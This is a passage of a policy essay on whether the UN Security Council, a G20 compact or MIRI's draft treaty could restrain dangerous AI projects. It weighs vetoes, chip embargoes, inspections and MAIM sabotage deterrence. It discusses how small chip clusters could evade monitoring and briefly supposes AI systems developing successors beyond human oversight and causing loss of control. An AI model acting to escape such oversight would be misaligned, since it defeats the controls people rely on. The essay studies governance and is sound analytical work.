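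The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council's debates have some legal value even without a resolution, because governments that keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" help to form customary international law. Repetition can make an idea harder to reject, but a speech calling for human control is weak evidence that a government thinks the law requires it, especially when that government wants to define human control for itself. The centre is more persuasive when it says that a new Council body on AI would need the permanent members to agree, which they do not.

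Britain brought AI to the Council in 2023 but has chosen the G20, a group of large economies that includes all five permanent members, for its main proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The stated aims are that people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

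The G20 includes countries such as India, Japan and Brazil that have no permanent Council seat, and it can discuss AI without first deciding whether AI threatens the peace. But it works by consensus and cannot bind anyone, so the United States could block the compact or ignore it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relayed a report by Politico on 4 December, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles to the plan.

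## Measures against AI projects: what a Council vote would add

A Security Council vote could matter a great deal for a dangerous AI project in a country without a veto, but not at all for one in the United States or China. Both countries have a veto, and together they host most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

An authorization may permit coercion, oblige others not to interfere, oblige the target to comply, oblige third states to help, and give people reason to believe the measure is warranted. Who runs the project and where determines which of these effects a vote could have.

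### Five kinds of project

| Project | Could a resolution pass? | What the vote would add |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States or China | No, unless that government agrees | No permission and no duties, though the votes for a vetoed draft may be evidence |
| In a permanent member's close ally | Only if the danger alarms the protector too | Permission, non-interference, help from third states and strong evidence, but only a weak moral duty on the host |
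| In a state with no protector | Yes, if nine members support it | The same effects, with weaker evidence |
| Run by a private group that the host cannot stop | Probably | Mainly help from third states, because the host can permit force itself |
| An openly released model with no single site | Doubtful, because it needs rules for every country | Mainly duties on governments, because force has no clear target |

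The United States could veto any Chapter VII measure against a project in Texas, and China could do the same for one in Shenzhen. The public might still learn something from the vote. If fourteen members, including close American allies, voted for a pause and only the United States voted against, people in Texas would have good reason to worry.

Other governments could also act on that worry without an authorization, by refusing to sell what the project needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, points out that AI chips depend on few suppliers. Its *Summary* (2026) says that the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC's machines come only from ASML in the Netherlands. A Dutch export ban could slow even a superpower's project, though only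 gradually, because the machines already sold would keep running.

If the project is in the territory of a permanent member's ally, that member can usually block action. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) finds the same weakness in nuclear controls. But China let the Council sanction North Korea after its first nuclear test, and a permanent member may have more to fear from an ally's AI project than from an ally's bomb. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern, because they too would suffer if it lost control.

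A protector's vote against its own ally would be unusually strong evidence, but it might be unnecessary. A country hosting an AI project that depends on American chips and protection would probably stop the project if Washington asked, so a resolution would be likely only after private pressure had failed.

A project's owner may affect the chance of a veto as much as its host state does. On 1 March 2026, drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. If the Council proposed to order a Gulf state to close such a site, the United States might veto the order to protect an American company's property, even if it cared little about the host government.

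A resolution could both pass easily and have all five effects to some degree in only one of the five cases, that of a state with no protector. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because North Korea kept its weapons despite sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites analysts who think North Korea is keeping its possible return to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargaining chip.

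An embargo might work better against an AI project, because the project needs a steady supply of parts that few companies make. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The most useful effect of the vote would then be to oblige third states to help. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the Charter does not bind its government to carry out Council decisions, though it has followed them voluntarily before, as when it banned trade with North Korea in 2017. An embargo would also come too late if the host already had enough chips to finish its system.

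If a private group runs the project and the host government cannot stop it, that government can lawfully invite foreign forces in without the Council's approval. A resolution would still help if two rival governments claimed to speak for the country. It could also require banks everywhere to freeze the group's money. In June 2008 the Council unanimously authorized states working with Somalia's transitional government to pursue pirates in Somali waters, even though that government had already consented. A permanent member would have little reason to protect such a group unless the group had ties to that member's companies or intelligence service.

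The greater difficulty would be finding the group. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect a site with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years, and permission to raid the site would be of little use if nobody knew where it was.

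Copies of an openly released model may be held at thousands of sites. Anyone can copy the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and nobody can recall them. Bombing the laboratory that made the model would not remove the copies. The Council could instead order every government to forbid people to host the model or train it further, following the precedent of resolution 1540. But companies in both the United States and China release open models, and either government could veto rules that hurt those companies. If both voted for such rules, their votes would be strong evidence that the model was dangerous.

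Compliance would be uneven. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using released models but feasible to prevent large modifications, and they propose limiting further training to 10²³ computing operations. Their own figures suggest that even this limit would be hard to enforce. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many operations in about ten weeks, and their plan leaves groups of chips that small unmonitored.

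### Who is left unprotected

The Council is least able to authorize measures against the most advanced AI projects, because they are in the United States and China, which can both veto a resolution. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. By that estimate, the Council could act most freely against projects about two years behind the leaders. Stopping those projects would do little good while the leaders continued, since the leaders would reach most new dangers first, but it would do much more good if the United States and China had already stopped.

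Defenders of partial enforcement can reply that the people near a project deserve protection even if the Council cannot protect everyone. This is convincing when the danger is local. If the host's system might shut down power stations in neighbouring countries, stopping it would make people there safer, even if projects in Texas or Shenzhen continued.

The reply is weaker if a failure anywhere would harm everyone. Suppose three projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global disaster. The total risk is about 14 percent, and stopping one project reduces it to about 10 percent. But if the engineers and investors from the stopped project join the other two, and the extra speed raises the risk of each to 7.5 percent, the total returns to about 14 percent and the people the measure was meant to protect are no safer.

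The Council would also claim to protect the host's own citizens, who would lose whatever the project might have given them. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing its benefits. He cites a UN advisory body's finding that the G7 countries had joined every leading international AI governance initiative it examined, while more than a hundred states had joined none. Stopping a dangerous system can be justified even if enforcement is partial, but the host's citizens have much less reason to accept a permanent ban that spares richer countries, especially if they receive no access to AI services in return.

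### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 begins with the two countries that the Council cannot coerce. It would forbid all its members to develop superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
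- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s must be in a facility that inspectors monitor.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. According to MIRI's summary, they may remain the only members. The Executive Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and sets detailed limits. The head of that body could tighten or loosen urgent limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them.

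| | Security Council | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Almost every state has joined, and leaving offers no escape from coercion | States can stay out, but then lose access to AI chips and may face attack |
| Voting power | Nine of fifteen members and no veto, with ten elected seats | Both members must agree, with no elected seats |
| Judging one's own case | A permanent member can veto enforcement against itself | Either member can block an inspection of its own sites |
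| Review | No court can generally annul a resolution | The Executive Council reviews its own members' use of force |

On the Shapley–Shubik index, the Security Council's ten elected members together hold 1.9 percent of the voting power. Under the treaty, the United States and China would each hold half and all other states none. The other treaty members could request inspections, raise disputes and help define forbidden research, but the two governments could amend the treaty by themselves and bind everyone to the changes. Even the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members to ratify an amendment.

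Scher and colleagues defend the small Executive Council because it reflects who has power over AI and can change the rules quickly, though they leave room for it to expand. The great powers gave a similar defence of their privileges in 1945. The draft improves on that bargain in one important respect, because the United States and China would have to accept the same limits as everyone else and admit each other's inspectors. Both would also receive all the technical body's information, so China could discover an American violation without winning a vote. Brazil or Nigeria would have no equal right to that information.

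The draft treaty's rule on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, is a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote. The draft treaty requires both members of its own Executive Council to agree to an inspection, even if one of them is the suspect.

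The draft also affects states that never join. Members may not normally sell them AI chips. If there is credible evidence that a state, whether or not it has joined, is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyber sabotage and air strikes. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons, minimize harm to civilians and stop once the danger has passed.

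These limits are stricter than those in many Council resolutions, but the draft makes the suspicion easy to establish, because it presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A non-member that repeated DeepSeek's 2024 training run could therefore become a target under a rule it had never accepted. If the United States then bombed the site, it would sit on the two-member body that judged the attack, and the consensus rule would presumably let it block a finding against itself.

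A treaty cannot remove the legal protection from attack of a state that has not joined it, so a Council vote could add the most in dealing with such states. If the United States and China agreed on the limits, they would have little reason to veto a resolution that extended those limits to every state and authorized specific measures to enforce them. Britain, France and Russia would still have to refrain from vetoing it, and at least four elected members would have to vote for it. All of these states could demand a share in running the system.

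Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. MIRI suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs, with verifiable limits later. The narrow American–Chinese arrangement on AI incidents, under discussion in September 2026, would be an early step in this process.

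### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain the leading AI projects without any authorization. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals, who might face permanent domination if it succeeded or disaster if it lost control. The rivals would then threaten to sabotage the project. If every leading state expected this, each would hold back from the most dangerous work. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

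The sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff may be the default outcome, and lists cyberattacks, corrupting a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such threats are credible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. They say minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, though more stable forms would include verification.

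The main objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) is that states could not tell when to act. Hendrycks has suggested attacking when thousands of AI systems begin doing AI research without human help. MIRI replies that this is very late, that progress towards it is gradual, and that a rival would struggle to observe it from abroad. States could demand inspections under threat of attack, but to know when to carry out the threat, they would need something they could already observe.

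MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would probably have months or years to respond, and that vague threats can work. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive.

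The threat of sabotage could restrain an American or Chinese project when no Council resolution could, but only by making the project harder and more expensive. It would not oblige other states to help or to stay out of the way, and an ally of the target could retaliate. It would also leave the decision to whichever states have the best hackers and missiles, and those states are even less accountable as a group than the permanent members.

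Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor. This argument fits a hostile government better than a careless company, and existing law requires more than a dangerous capability to justify self-defence. An attack on a rival's AI project could also cut off computing for a third country's hospitals. UNIDIR points out that the same data centres often serve armed forces and civilians, and that some of a country's computing may take place in neutral states.

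### What would make a mandate stronger

A Council mandate against an AI project would deserve more trust if the evidence came from people the mandate's sponsors did not control. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* recommends recurring briefings on AI for the Council and better use of its existing expert panels.

The Council would need inspectors to learn what a particular laboratory was doing, because briefings would not reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys methods that the United States and China could use to check on each other. Some of these methods need the other side's participation but do not rely on its honesty. For example, inspectors could ask a data centre's operators what its chips had been computing, rerun the work and compare the results.

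Gathering good evidence takes time. Scher and colleagues think that chips with secure built-in monitoring are two to five years away, so until then inspectors would have to visit in person, and the host might suspect them of stealing its companies' secrets. It is also unrealistic to expect inspectors to be completely independent. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that nuclear inspectors relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover secret work in Iraq and Iran. A temporary pause under Article 40 would reduce the danger of delay, although it would cost the host money if the project proved harmless.

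Applying the same limits to the permanent members would do the most to answer the charge of privilege, but it would also be the hardest condition to meet. A resolution could set one limit on training for all states and require the United States and China to admit inspectors on the same terms as the host. This would also reduce the chance that closing one project would speed up another. But either country could veto the resolution, and the American government has rejected global control of AI. If the Council waited for equal limits before acting, it might leave the host's neighbours exposed to a danger it could have stopped.

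This condition should therefore be stricter for longer measures. Unequal treatment is easier to justify for a three-month pause at a laboratory whose system has already attacked hospitals abroad than for a permanent ban on advanced AI in the laboratory's country. A permanent member that asks for such a ban should at least accept the same ban itself.

An expiry date would prevent a reverse veto, but it would also let one permanent member end the measure too early. The host might stop work, store its chips and wait for the measure to expire. The draft treaty has no expiry date because Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take decades. The Council could use different periods for different powers, such as thirty days for air strikes, a year for sanctions and several years for inspections. Each renewal would take up diplomats' time and give every permanent member another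 chance to demand concessions. But frequent renewals matter most for force, because acting on outdated evidence could kill people.

Reviewers outside the Council could examine whether the evidence was sound and the measure proportionate. A review before the Council acted could prevent a mistaken attack, but the reviewers would need access to secret intelligence and might take weeks. A later review would not delay the response to an emergency, but it would suit asset freezes better than air strikes, because a government can release frozen bank accounts but cannot undo the bombing of a laboratory. The Council could require at least a short review before any air strike and have other measures reviewed afterwards. However, the permanent members have resisted outside checks on the Council before, and any of them could threaten to veto the resolution unless the review clause was removed.
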